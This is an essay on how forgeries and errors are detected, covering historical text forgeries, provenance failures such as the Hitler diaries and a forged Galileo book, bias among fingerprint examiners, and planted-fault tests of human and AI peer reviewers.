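Charles Boyle, who had edited the letters, argued that Bentley had not proved them spurious, without claiming that they were genuine. He could have been right about any single clue. A later copyist might have turned Doric into Attic, for example, as a modern publisher might update old spelling. But that would not explain the cups or the town, so a defender needs a new excuse for each clue. Suppose there are five clues, and each has a one in five chance of an innocent explanation. If the explanations are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But a single inserted passage could account for several clues at once, so a critic can multiply the chances only if the clues, like Bentley's, are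 of different kinds and come from different parts of the text.

### Forgers and critics as rivals

The historian Anthony Grafton argues in *Forgers and Critics* (1990) that forgers and critics have improved each other's methods since antiquity. Forgers learn from each exposure what to avoid, so critics have to look for new signs of forgery. Some people did both. Erasmus, the Dutch scholar, showed that the letters between the philosopher Seneca and Saint Paul were fictitious, but he also wrote a treatise and passed it off as Saint Cyprian's. Annius of Viterbo, who forged whole ancient histories in the 1490s, published rules for telling reliable sources from false ones.

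According to Grafton, a forger has to imagine both how the text would have looked when it was new and how it should look now, after centuries of wear. He thinks even skilled forgers eventually fail at the first task, because they unknowingly fill the past with the life, thought and language of their own time.

Forgeries often become easier to detect as they age, because later readers no longer share the forger's assumptions. A fourth-century emperor with eighth-century officials would have seemed natural to readers in the eighth century. The claim is hard to test as a general law, though, because Grafton could study only forgers who were caught.

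The rivalry also produces false alarms. According to Biblical Archaeology Review, scholars first suspected that the Dead Sea Scrolls, the oldest known manuscripts of the Hebrew Bible, were medieval or even modern forgeries. The magazine describes such suspicion as healthy because it made other scholars show carefully that the scrolls were ancient.

### The Gospel of Jesus' Wife

In September 2012 Karen King, a historian at Harvard, presented a scrap of papyrus with eight broken lines of Coptic, the language of early Christian Egypt. Jesus says "my wife" in one line. Three days later the New Testament scholar Francis Watson suggested that the text was a patchwork of phrases from the Gospel of Thomas, a collection of sayings of Jesus. Scholars working together online soon traced nearly every word to Thomas, in pieces no more than four words long.

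This was not conclusive by itself, because an ancient author could have known the Gospel of Thomas, and phrases such as "Jesus said to them" occur in many gospels. Critics needed a link to a modern source, and they found one on a website.

Only one manuscript contains the whole Gospel of Thomas in Coptic. Michael Grondin, an amateur scholar, put an interlinear edition of it online, which gives an English equivalent under each Coptic word and keeps the manuscript's line breaks. The first line of the papyrus breaks off partway through a word at the same point as a line in that manuscript. This could be a coincidence, but the line also lacks a one-letter marker that Coptic grammar requires before the object of the verb. The manuscript and every other version of Grondin's edition have the marker, but a PDF from November 2002 omits it because of a typing error. In *Postscript*, Bernhard (2017)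 concludes that somebody composed the text from that file, and therefore after it appeared.

Further evidence came from an English translation that the papyrus's owner gave King in 2011 and Harvard released in 2015. Bernhard found that it includes two Coptic words that are missing from the papyrus but appear in the corresponding passages of Thomas. It translates one as "for" and the other, a conjunction, as "this", which is Grondin's odd rendering. Whoever prepared the translation seems to have taken the English from Grondin and forgotten to remove the words that the papyrus omits. Unlike with the council of 798, the dates settle who copied from whom, because Grondin began his edition long before 2011.

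Laboratories also tested the papyrus, and Harvard published the results in 2014. One radiocarbon test dated it to between the seventh and ninth centuries AD. An earlier test had dated it to between the fifth and third centuries BC, before Jesus was born. Radiocarbon dating shows when the papyrus plant died, and forgers can buy blank scraps of old papyrus. The ink was an ancient type of carbon pigment, but anyone can make it from soot. The tests could have exposed a forger who used new papyrus or modern ink, but they could not show that a text on old papyrus was old, although some news reports treated them as if they had.

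The same owner had supplied a Coptic fragment of the Gospel of John, apparently in the same handwriting and ink. In 2014 Christian Askeland, a specialist in Coptic manuscripts, saw that its line breaks followed a printed edition of 1924, with the copyist taking every second line. No ancient scribe could have copied that edition, and the manuscript it was based on had been buried until the 1920s. The laboratory date also helped in an unexpected way. Radiocarbon put the John papyrus in the seventh century or later, but as far as scholars know, people had stopped writing the fragment's dialect before then. Since one person seems to have written both fragments, the evidence against the John fragment also counted against the first one.

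In 2017 Bernhard described the debate over the papyrus's authenticity as apparently finished. By then a journalist's investigation of its ownership had also suggested that it was forged, but most of the textual evidence had been online since the autumn of 2012.

### When the evidence does not settle it

The Secret Gospel of Mark has divided scholars for more than sixty years. In 1958 Morton Smith, a historian at Columbia University, photographed a Greek letter at the monastery of Mar Saba, near Jerusalem. Somebody had copied it, in what looks like eighteenth-century handwriting, onto the blank pages at the back of a book printed in 1646. The heading names Clement of Alexandria, a Christian writer who lived around 200, as the author. The letter quotes a longer, secret version of Mark's gospel that no other source mentions.

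Some scholars accept the letter as Clement's, some think an ancient or medieval author imitated him, and some accuse Smith of forging it. Each side has used the methods described above. Stephen Carlson argued in *The Gospel Hoax* (2005) that the letter contains an anachronism. The letter compares corrupted truth to salt that has lost its savour by being mixed with something else, and Carlson thought this comparison assumed free-flowing table salt, a product of the twentieth century. Critics replied that people in antiquity ground salt and adulterated it too.

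In 1995, Andrew Criddle argued that the letter resembles Clement too closely. An author's new work normally contains some words found nowhere else in their writing. The letter has few of these, but many words that Clement used exactly once elsewhere. An imitator who worked from an index of Clement's vocabulary might produce this pattern. But the argument rests on only a handful of words, and it would not show when the imitator lived.

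Handwriting has not resolved the matter either. Carlson saw a forger's hesitation in the shaky strokes, but he worked from printed reproductions, and others traced the shakiness to the printing. A Greek handwriting examiner who compared the photographs with Smith's own Greek thought that Smith had probably not written the letter. A specialist in Greek manuscripts judged the hand a modern imitation. Nobody has tested the ink, because the pages were later removed from the book and are now missing.

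The case lacks an anachronism that everyone accepts, or a copied error like the one in Grondin's file. Without either, critics have to argue about how closely the letter should resemble Clement's writing, and they don't agree. The lack of any mention of the gospel in other sources is weak evidence of forgery, since the letter describes the gospel as secret.

The Praeneste fibula shows how a critic can be too suspicious. It is a gold brooch that Wolfgang Helbig, a German archaeologist, made public in Rome in the 1880s. Scholars who accept its Latin inscription date it to the seventh century BC, which makes it one of the oldest known. The text reads *Manios med fhefhaked Numasioi*, "Manius made me for Numerius". In classical Latin this would be *Manius me fecit Numerio*, so all four words have an older form. McDonald (2020) explains in *Fake or Fortune* that these forms lie between classical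 Latin and its reconstructed ancestor, as linguists would expect.

Some scholars found this too good to be true. In 1980 Margherita Guarducci, an expert on ancient inscriptions, argued that the brooch was a forgery and that Helbig was behind it. According to Archaeology Magazine, which included the brooch in a list of hoaxes, she thought the lettering was clumsy compared with genuine inscriptions, as if an amateur had engraved it. Some reference works also listed the brooch as a fake.

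In 2011 Edilberto Formigli and Daniela Ferro examined the brooch's gold with an electron microscope. They found tiny crystals inside the engraved lines that form on the surface of gold only over centuries. Italy's national research council announced that the brooch was authentic, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Cnr fibula prenestina e autentica* reported. The argument had by then lasted more than a century, according to Mangani (2014) in *La Fibula Prenestina*.

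Microscopy could date the writing on the gold as well as the object itself, whereas radiocarbon could date the papyrus but not its writing. Scratching old gold in the 1880s would have exposed fresh metal, so the crystals inside the lines are evidence of the writing's age. Soot-based ink on papyrus doesn't allow a similar check.

The philologists were wrong to treat a perfect fit as evidence of forgery. A genuine inscription should fit what linguists know about early Latin, but a forgery will fit equally well only if the forger knew the same linguistics. McDonald notes that it isn't clear that the dealer linked to the brooch had this knowledge. The argument that an inscription is "too good to be true" therefore depends on a particular forger's abilities, and a critic who can't name the forger has little basis for it.

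### Why nobody knows the error rate

Black-box tests have given at least approximate error rates for handwriting examiners, but nobody has run such a test on a large group of philologists. Philologists usually choose which texts to investigate, know what others have said about them, and may take years over one case. The final verdict is often just the opinion they agree on, with no independent evidence to check it against. The brooch is a rare exception, but one false alarm is not enough to estimate an error rate.

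Organisers could test experts by mixing newly excavated, unpublished texts with letters that trained classicists had composed in the style of a minor ancient author. But the test would measure performance only against the forgers who took part, and the handwriting trials showed how much results depend on who the forgers are.

Estimates of how common forgeries are are also uncertain. Grafton reports that perhaps half of the surviving legal documents from the Merovingian kingdom, which covered much of what is now France until 751, are fakes, as are two-thirds of the documents issued to clergy before 1100. These figures leave out undetected fakes and may include genuine documents that critics wrongly judged to be fake.

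Such numbers also make it harder to establish what was normal in a period, because critics learn this from its surviving texts. If many of these are forged, a forger's habits can become part of the standard for judging the next document. Valla's use of the false letter from Pope Melchiades is a small example.

The method depends most on a critic who knows the period better than the forger did. Valla knew classical Latin far better than the forger of the Donation, and saw at once that a Roman emperor would not write that way. He knew eighth-century Latin less well, so he missed the evidence that could have dated the forgery. The most telling clue in the Gospel of Jesus' Wife was a typing error. Whoever assembled the text probably knew little Coptic and copied the error, which a fluent reader would have corrected.

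A language model trained on most of the surviving Latin would be harder to catch by its vocabulary than any of these forgers. If Kalai and colleagues are right, it would be weakest on obscure facts. A specialist who knows those facts could catch the inventions, but a general reviewer, who knows them no better than the model does, would have to look them up.

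## Provenance, and how expectation misleads experts

A reviewer who cannot judge a document's content can still ask where it came from. A forger cannot improve a document's provenance, the record of who has owned it, by working harder on the ink or the wording. In several famous failures, experts accepted an object without this evidence and then explained away the oddities they noticed.

### Tracing an object's owners

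Provenance research starts with the object. CODART, a network of museum curators, recommends examining and photographing both the front and back of a painting, because old labels, stamps and seals can identify a missing owner. The researcher then turns to the files of museums and dealers. IFAR's *Provenance Guide*, from a foundation for art research, advises noting the object's dimensions, inscriptions and any change in its condition, listing the exhibitions and publications that included it, and recording gaps in ownership. Such details help show whether an old record describes this object or a similar one. Each change of owner needs its own evidence, such as a will, a receipt or an auction record, preferably from somebody with no stake in the present sale.

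A reliable record of ownership can show whether a book is genuine when inspection cannot, because a good forgery can also have old paper and a convincing style. If a library listed a book in 1620, and documents trace that same copy to its present owner, no modern forger printed it, however odd it looks. A forgery has no history before its forger made it, so the forger has to invent earlier owners, and a researcher can check these against records the forger does not control.

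According to the National Gallery of Australia's *How to Read Provenance Information*, unbroken chains of ownership are extremely rare, partly because sellers may insist on confidentiality. A gap is therefore weak evidence of forgery. A long chain is also less reliable than it looks, because every transfer in it has to be true. If there are five transfers and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59% (0.9⁵).

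Some provenance records improve suspiciously over time. Justnes and Rasmussen (2021), in *More Dubious Dead Sea Scrolls*, compared old versions of a Norwegian collector's catalogue and website. In 1999 he listed two of his fragments as having "unknown previous owners". By December 2002 he said they came from a private Swiss collection that had held them from 1952 to 1999. By June 2004 he had changed those dates to 1956 to 1995 and named the first owner as Kando, the Bethlehem dealer who had sold many of the genuine scrolls. A signed statement from Kando's son supports this version, but it identifies the fragments by the collector's own catalogue numbers, so he must have written it after the sale. The Kando story therefore adds little to the case that the fragments are genuine, though none of this proves they are fake.

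### The Hitler diaries

In April 1982 two journalists from the German magazine *Stern* visited Henke, the archivist in charge of Nazi party records at West Germany's Federal Archives. As he recalls in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, they showed him loose sheets in what looked like Adolf Hitler's handwriting but did not mention that the collection included diaries. He could not test scattered pages by their content, so he recommended handwriting experts and laboratory tests. In May a state police laboratory concluded that Hitler seemed to have written the sheets, and an American and a Swiss expert agreed.

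The mistake was in the choice of known samples. According to DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries*, Konrad Kujau, who forged the diaries, had also written some of the samples that the experts used for comparison, so they were partly comparing his handwriting with his own. Henke's archive had also supplied genuine Hitler autographs, but mixing them with Kujau's forgeries may have made matters worse, because Kujau's habits would then look like part of Hitler's natural variation.

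DW writes that experts confirmed the authenticity of the first three diaries. Henke says that the experts saw only loose sheets and that his archive learned of the diaries when the public did. He had his employer's reputation to defend, but he also handled the sheets, and his account is much more detailed than DW's. If he is right, *Stern* treated a verdict on a few pages as if it covered sixty volumes.

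In March 1983 a federal police scientist warned that at least one sheet might contain a paper whitener unknown in Hitler's lifetime. *Stern* announced the diaries on 22 April without waiting for him to confirm it. Henke then obtained three volumes, which he and a colleague examined separately so that neither could influence the other. The volumes contained almost nothing that newspapers had not printed, and they mentioned a law that was never issued. Four more volumes contained mistakes copied from a postwar collection of Hitler's speeches. In one entry Hitler, aged 48, receives a telegram congratulating him on fifty years in the army. Hitler had in fact sent the telegram to a general.

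Henke thought that any historian of the period could have exposed the diaries, but *Stern*'s reporters and managers had kept the magazine's own historians out. Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries* reports that Charles Hamilton, a New York autograph dealer, looked at photocopies and found the handwriting too consistent and too smooth.

### A Galileo with no past

In 2005 two Italian dealers offered a New York bookseller an unusual copy of *Sidereus Nuncius*, the 1610 book in which Galileo announced mountains on the Moon and four moons of Jupiter. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Faking Galileo*, the bookseller paid half a million dollars for it. It had Galileo's signature, the library stamp of his friend Prince Cesi, and watercolours of the Moon where other copies have etchings. Horst Bredekamp, a German art historian, concluded that it was a proof copy and that Galileo had painted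 the pictures himself. He assembled a team of specialists in Berlin, who declared the book authentic in two volumes published in 2011.

The team had noticed many oddities, but the proof-copy theory explained them. The paper was poor, for instance, and a printer might well use cheap paper for proofs. Poor paper fits a forgery just as well, but the team did not seriously consider forgery.

The specialists also relied on one another. Paul Needham, a Princeton librarian who studied the printing, knew that Bredekamp had authenticated the drawings. Bredekamp relied on assurances that the paper and binding were genuine. The paper specialists took no fibre samples, because nobody had disputed the paper. Readers of the two volumes saw several experts agree, but each expert's confidence depended partly on the others' opinions. The book's ownership history could have provided a separate check, but the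 bookseller disclosed only that the book came from Argentina, and the team did not investigate further.

In 2009 Owen Gingerich, a Harvard astronomer, argued that the drawings were forged. One showed the Moon sideways, as it appears on a surviving sheet of sketches where Galileo had turned it to save space. A defender replied that a forger this skilled would have understood the picture and avoided the mistake. A reviewer of *A Galileo Forgery*, in which the team later corrected itself, suspects that academic elitism kept people from taking such early warnings seriously.

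Nick Wilding, a historian at Georgia State University, received the first two volumes to review and made comparisons that the team had skipped. Genuine examples of Cesi's stamp have a break in one of the lines around the emblem, but in this copy the line was continuous. The inventory of Cesi's library did not list the book. The title page had a misprint that Wilding had seen in only one other copy, which had come from one of the same dealers. A blot on the page matched a flaw in a 1964 facsimile.

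Needham compared the book with a genuine copy and agreed in 2012 that it was a forgery. X-ray and infrared tests, which left the paper intact, had been inconclusive. The team then took fibre samples and found a kind of cotton that papermakers did not use until the late eighteenth century. Needham thought an expert with a magnifying glass should have seen at once that the text had not been printed from movable type.

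Wilding later showed that a Galileo manuscript at the University of Michigan was a forgery. Georgia State University's *The Document Detective* reports that the manuscript's watermark matches one in documents from 1790. Discover's *Location and Tidy Penmanship Clued Experts to This Galileo Forgery* adds that an archbishop of Pisa had certified the manuscript after comparing it with a Galileo letter he owned. As with the Hitler samples, his certificate could be no more reliable than the evidence that his own letter was genuine.

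### The museum's scroll fragments

Between 2009 and 2014 the founder of the Museum of the Bible in Washington bought 16 supposed fragments of the Dead Sea Scrolls from four sellers. Nobody knew where they had been found. According to the museum's *Dead Sea Scrolls Fragments*, many people assumed that they came from the Kando family and therefore from the original caves. This assumption was weak because it relied on a famous name instead of records. In 2016 leading scholars published 13 of the fragments as ancient.

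Doubts soon followed, and in 2019 the museum hired an independent team led by Colette Loll, an art fraud investigator. In a report the museum released in March 2020, the team unanimously concluded that all 16 were modern forgeries. National Geographic's *'Dead Sea Scrolls' at the Museum of the Bible are all forgeries* describes the evidence. The forger had probably written on scraps of ancient leather, perhaps from old shoes. Microscopy showed that ink had pooled in cracks and run over torn edges that would not have existed when the leather was new. Scholars had noticed the clumsy lettering but attributed it to untrained scribes. Loll's team thought it was clumsy because the forger had struggled to write on a brittle surface.

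All the fragments were made in the same way, which suggests a common origin, although they had seemed to come from four sources because they had four sellers. Evidence against one fragment therefore counted against the rest, as with the two Coptic papyri. The sellers may themselves have been deceived.

Emanuel Tov, an editor of the 2016 book, objected that Loll's team had not run the same tests on undisputed scrolls and so could not say what was normal. His objection weakens the chemical evidence. The team found signs that someone had removed the hair with lime, which scholars had considered a later technique, but a few genuine scrolls may have had the same treatment. The objection has less effect on the evidence from the ink, which shows that the leather cracked before anyone wrote on it.

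The publisher retracted the book in August 2020, with its editors still divided. Klawans (2025) points out in *The Case for Retraction of Academic Authentications of Forged Fragments* that other publications of similar fragments remain on sale or in journals without a warning. A scholar who uses those fragments as known samples could repeat the mistake made with the Hitler diaries.

### What fingerprint examiners do when told a story

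Psychologists call it contextual bias when irrelevant information changes how someone performs a task. The best-known experiments involve fingerprint examiners, who compare a crime-scene mark, often smudged or partial, with a clear print from a suspect.

A real error prompted much of this interest. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI matched a print from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Several other examiners confirmed the match, and the FBI arrested him. *A Biased Opinion* recounts that Spanish police then found a better match, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI admitted its mistake. This was a miss, because the examiners had accepted a wrong attribution. A computer had picked out Mayfield's print from a huge database, and the larger the database, the closer the best coincidental match will be. The US Justice Department's Inspector General later found that examiners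 had also reasoned backwards, "finding" details in the blurred print after seeing them in Mayfield's clear one.

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the case to test five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested without notice at some point in the next year. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints, said it was the FBI's mistaken match, and asked them to ignore that and judge the prints alone. Each pair was actually one that the same examiner had declared a match in 2000. This time only one examiner declared a match, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. Two other examiners, who had not heard the story, confirmed all five matches, so the three reversals were false alarms. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias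 and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton, a fingerprint examiner, had been certain that nobody would change their mind.

With only five examiners, a result of four in five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Dror and colleagues reply that even if another 45 examiners had all kept their original decisions, roughly a tenth of the total would still have changed theirs (strictly 4 in 50, or 8%). But the experiment had no control group that looked at old prints again without being told a story, so it cannot show how many examiners would have changed their minds anyway.

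Dror and Charlton's next study had such a control. Six examiners each judged eight pairs that they had judged years before. Half the pairs came without case information, and the other half came with an everyday but misleading detail, such as a statement that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime.

| Earlier decision | Changed without case information | Changed with misleading information |
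|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| No match | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Examiners changed 8% of their decisions without a misleading detail, the same share as in the hypothetical group of 50, and 17% with one. If the details had no effect, the six changes would still split at least this unevenly between the two conditions about two-thirds of the time, so this study alone is weak evidence of bias. Some examiners given misleading details abandoned correct matches, but none declared a false match after hearing of a confession.

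In an earlier experiment, 27 students did shift towards matches. On unclear prints, the share of "match" answers rose from 47% to 58% when students first read about violent crimes and saw photographs of the victims. It reached 66% when the words "guilty" and "same" also flashed on the screen. On clear prints, the stories made no significant difference. All the students went through the conditions in the same order, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the rise. Together, the three studies make it likely that context affects difficult comparisons, but they don't show how often this happens in casework.

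### Revealing information in sequence

Sequential unmasking controls what examiners know at each stage. A case manager first removes irrelevant facts, such as a confession. The examiner then studies the questioned item alone and writes down which features are usable. The examiner sees the known sample only after making these notes. If the comparison leads the examiner to revise them, the original version stays on file beside the change. Any other information the examiner needs comes last, starting with what is least likely to bias the result.

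Some experiments support documenting the mark before seeing the comparison print. When 20 fingerprint examiners counted the details in crime-scene marks, they reported 12.7 on average when they saw the mark alone and 10.1 when the suspect's matching print lay beside it. *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* (Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim) found that seeing a non-matching print made examiners more likely to call a mark good enough to compare, even when the mark was very poor. But Schiffer and Champod found in 2007 that neither case information nor a comparison print affected how many details people reported. None of these studies measured how many wrong conclusions the procedure prevents. The FBI laboratory nevertheless adopted it after the Mayfield case.

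Withholding information can also cause errors. *Stern* kept its experts from learning about the diaries, and Henke could do little with isolated sheets. A handwriting examiner may need to know that a writer was ill, and an object's ownership history is relevant to whether it is a forgery. One solution is for some people to study the object and others its ownership history, and to combine their findings only when both have finished. Loll's team worked roughly this way, since its report did not cover provenance.

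### Blind verification

In blind verification, a second examiner studies the same material and records a conclusion before seeing the first examiner's notes or conclusion. A third person deals with any disagreement. The laboratory also has to send non-matches and undecided cases, because if it sent only matches, the request itself would reveal the first examiner's conclusion. In the Mayfield case, the FBI's verifier knew that a colleague had already declared a match.

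The best evidence for the method comes from tests in which examiners happened to judge the same items independently. In Ulery and colleagues' 2011 study of 169 fingerprint examiners, a second examiner would have caught every false match (a miss) and most of the wrongly rejected matches (false alarms). Hicklin and colleagues' handwriting test gave a similar result. The method also creates work. In the fingerprint research, a second examiner reproduced 87% of correct matches, so about one in eight would have needed a third opinion.

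A second opinion is little help, though, when the evidence itself is misleading, as with the twins in the handwriting test. Even two people who had never met would both have compared Kujau's diaries with Kujau's samples. AI checkers with similar training may likewise miss the same errors.

### Blind tests in ordinary work

A blind test measures how well the whole system works. Someone outside the unit prepares a case with a known answer, gives it realistic paperwork and submits it through the usual channel. The examiner handles it as real work. The organiser compares the examiner's conclusion with the known answer and reports any error back.

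Many tests described as blind do not meet this standard. In *To err was forbidden*, Found counts 77,900 opinions that handwriting examiners gave in "blind trials" between 2000 and 2008. The examiners did not know the answers and received corrective feedback afterwards, but they knew they were taking a test, which Found lists as a limitation. He also estimates, half in jest, that about a third of examiners are annoyed by such research, refuse to take part or attack the experimenters.

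Hidden tests are uncommon. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that about 10% of publicly funded crime laboratories used them in 2014, down from 27% in 2002. Comparable figures for sequential unmasking and blind verification are hard to find. Hidden tests take a lot of work to prepare, and a laboratory needs many of them to learn much about rare errors. If it gives its examiners five a month for a year and they get all 60 right, their true error rate on such cases could still be as high as 5%.

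## How many planted faults peer reviewers catch

In the 1990s, editors at medical journals began testing their reviewers by planting known faults in a manuscript, sending it out for review and counting how many the reviewers reported. Reviewers typically caught between a quarter and a third of the serious faults.

### A finished account, read on trust

In peer review, a journal asks researchers in the same field for advice before its editor decides whether to publish a manuscript. The reviewers receive a finished account with methods, tables and conclusions, but usually not the data behind it. They judge whether the question matters, whether the methods could answer it and whether the conclusions follow, and they suggest improvements. Martyn (2011) estimates in *Peer review* that a review takes at least a couple of hours and adds that hardly any reviewers have had training.

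A reviewer could ask for the raw data, repeat the analyses and check every reference, but Smith (2006), who edited the medical journal BMJ for 13 years, writes in *Peer review* that such reviews are "vanishingly rare". The BMJ reserved the right to request raw data but did so only once or twice, because reviewing the data proved difficult, slow and expensive. Peer review relies on trust instead. If researchers report that a study had 200 patients, Smith wrote in Times Higher Education, reviewers and editors assume that it did.

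Because reviewers assume good faith, they are poorly equipped to catch internally consistent fabrication. They have the manuscript, but no known samples to compare it with and few outside records to check it against. Someone who invents a trial can describe perfect randomisation and make the tables agree with the conclusions. A reviewer looking for weak methods might even prefer the invented trial to a real one in which patients moved away and equipment broke down.

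A fabricator can also choose the result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers read one of two versions of a trial report that differed only in the main finding. Reviewers found fewer errors in the version with a positive result, rated its methods higher and were more likely to recommend publishing it.

### Faults planted in medical manuscripts

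In 1998 Baxt and colleagues tested 203 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with a manuscript about an invented study, in which they had planted major and minor faults. Most reviewers missed two-thirds of the major faults. Spencer (2013), in *The problem with peer review in scientific publishing*, describes these as unscientific methods and plainly wrong analyses. The minor faults included unreported harm to participants and fabricated references.

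The same year, Godlee et al. took a paper that the BMJ had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. According to Martyn, who worked on the study, a few reviewers found four or five and quite a lot found none. The experiment also tested whether hiding the authors' names or requiring reviewers to sign their reports improved the reviews. Neither helped, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. Reviewers who didn't know the authors' names found about as many faults but were less likely to recommend rejection, so hiding the names seems to have changed their threshold for rejecting a paper more than their ability to find faults.

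In the largest experiment, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested training for reviewers. They recruited just over 600 BMJ reviewers and sent them three papers over about a year, each with nine major and five minor faults. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major faults. One group then attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-study package, and the rest had no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

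| Group | Major faults found in second paper (of 9) | Major faults found in third paper (of 9) | Recommended rejecting second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-study | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more fault in the second paper. In the third, the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how well each reviewer had done at the start. The later averages also slightly overstate how well reviewers do, because those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer faults in it than those who stayed. A Cochrane review of ten studies concludes that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

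*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, where patients are assigned to treatments in a way that favours one group. They were especially likely to miss faults concerning the context of the study. One explanation is that reviewers can see biased randomisation in the methods section but need knowledge from outside the paper to judge context.

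A few reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the test manuscripts came from published articles. Some then assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had planted faults and looked harder for them.

### What the counts leave out

A reviewer who reports few faults was not necessarily fooled. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, reviewed a paper in which the BMJ had planted eight faults as a test. In a letter (Greenhalgh and Wells), she recalls telling the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to write a fuller report. Nobody took up the offer. She suspects that many other reviewers also stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper.

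Schroter and colleagues accept that this may have happened in their trial too. But it can't explain all the misses, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop and still found fewer faults than those who did. Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection noticed the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who did.

Reviewers look better if we count verdicts instead of faults. Among those without training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. If a journal asked two such reviewers and they judged independently, both would fail to recommend rejection only about 6% of the time (0.24²). However, that paper had nine major faults, and one with a single major fault would be much harder to catch. On the first paper, a reviewer had on average a 29% chance of spotting any given major fault (2.58 out of 9). Two independent reviewers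 would then catch it about half the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.29)^2 \approx 0.50$$

For a fault that few people notice, the chance would be much lower.

Nobody counted false alarms in these experiments, so the results can't show whether training made Schroter's reviewers more discerning or just more critical.

An older experiment hints that false alarms may be common. Smith describes how Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers, with invented authors and institutions, to the journals that had printed them. The journals recognised three of the papers and rejected eight of the other nine for poor quality. The sample is tiny, and Peters and Ceci blamed the rejections on bias against obscure institutions, but the result suggests that reviewers' criticism of a paper is weak evidence that it is unsound.

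### Bohannon's invented cancer study

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon tested journals instead of individual reviewers. He wrote a paper claiming that a molecule slowed the growth of cancer cells, invented its authors and their institutions, and filled it with errors that a competent reviewer should have seen. He sent it to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors a fee.

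According to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), 157 journals had accepted the fake paper and 98 had rejected it when *Science* published the results, an acceptance rate of 62% among journals that had reached a decision. Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be abandoned.

Not all the rejections showed that reviewers had caught the faults. *Science Magazine "Sting Operation" Catches Predatory Journals In the Act*, a Slashdot post by sciencehabit, reports that only 36 journals sent substantive comments that recognised the scientific problems. At least 62 of the 98 rejections therefore came without such comments, and some of those journals may have rejected the paper for unrelated reasons. When a review did raise a serious problem, Bohannon returned a "revised" version with more photographs of lichens and fancier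 formatting but the same fatal flaws, as he explains in a passage quoted by Columbia Journalism Review. PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, rejected the paper and, according to INFOdocket's *Scholarly Publishing* (2013), was the only journal to point out its potential ethical problems.

Critics, including Brembs on his blog, objected that Bohannon had no control group because he sent the paper to no subscription journals. Harnad (2013), in a comment on Bohannon's article, agreed that only a comparison with subscription journals could show that the problem was specific to open access, though he expected open-access journals to do worse anyway. The sample was also not typical of open-access journals, because 137 of the 304 targets were on a list of possible predatory publishers, which take authors' fees and provide little or no real review.

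The experiment shows that many journals did little or no checking. It is weaker evidence of how well careful reviewers detect fabrication, because Bohannon made his paper easy to reject. If he had invented a sound experiment with plausible results, a careful reviewer might well have recommended publication.

### Is catching invention the reviewer's job?

A common defence of peer review is that it exists to judge and improve research and was not designed to catch fraud. Greenhalgh argues that reviewing is a matter of interpretation and judgement, and complains that the BMJ's staff treated it as a technical task of spotting errors. In Martyn's chapter, an imaginary dialogue with Socrates, the editor says that most editors want reviewers to improve papers and help choose the ones that will interest readers. Smith is much more critical of peer review, but he agrees that it was not designed to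 catch fraud and thinks reviewers sometimes catch it by chance.

This defence is fair for fabricated data, since a reviewer with two hours and no access to patient files can hardly be blamed for not noticing that the patients never existed. It works less well for the planted faults. Biased randomisation can make a trial's conclusion worthless, and a reviewer who misses it has failed at judging the research, which the defence says is the reviewer's job.

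The defence also doesn't fit how other people use peer review. Smith recalls a journalist who wanted to put a BMJ paper on the front page of the *Financial Times*. The news editor asked whether it had been peer reviewed, apparently treating peer review as sufficient assurance. Doctors rely on journals when they choose treatments. But a reviewer's approval means only that an expert assumed the reported events took place and found the account plausible. *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* notes that two fraudulent stem cell papers by Hwang Woo-suk passed review at *Science*.

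Martyn's Socrates suggests that reviewers' mistakes matter less because thousands of readers can criticise a paper once it is in print. Readers find errors that reviewers missed, but individual readers are not very good at it. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Most readers, like the reviewers, have only the published account, so a larger audience is far more helpful for catching visible contradictions than consistent fabrication.

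### AI reviewers take the same test

Researchers have recently revived the planted-fault experiment to test AI systems that review papers. In an early trial described in *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*, OpenAI's GPT-4 found 7 of 13 planted errors, about as many as human reviewers did. In another trial, it overlooked major problems and focused on typos.

Newer models do better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 faults in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model again found no more faults, so the gain came from combining systems that missed different ones. Litvak cites a similar test across eight subject areas in which the best setup caught 71.6% of the faults.

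All seven faults that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system's review pointed out that some might have gone unreported, although a careful human reviewer might have done so.

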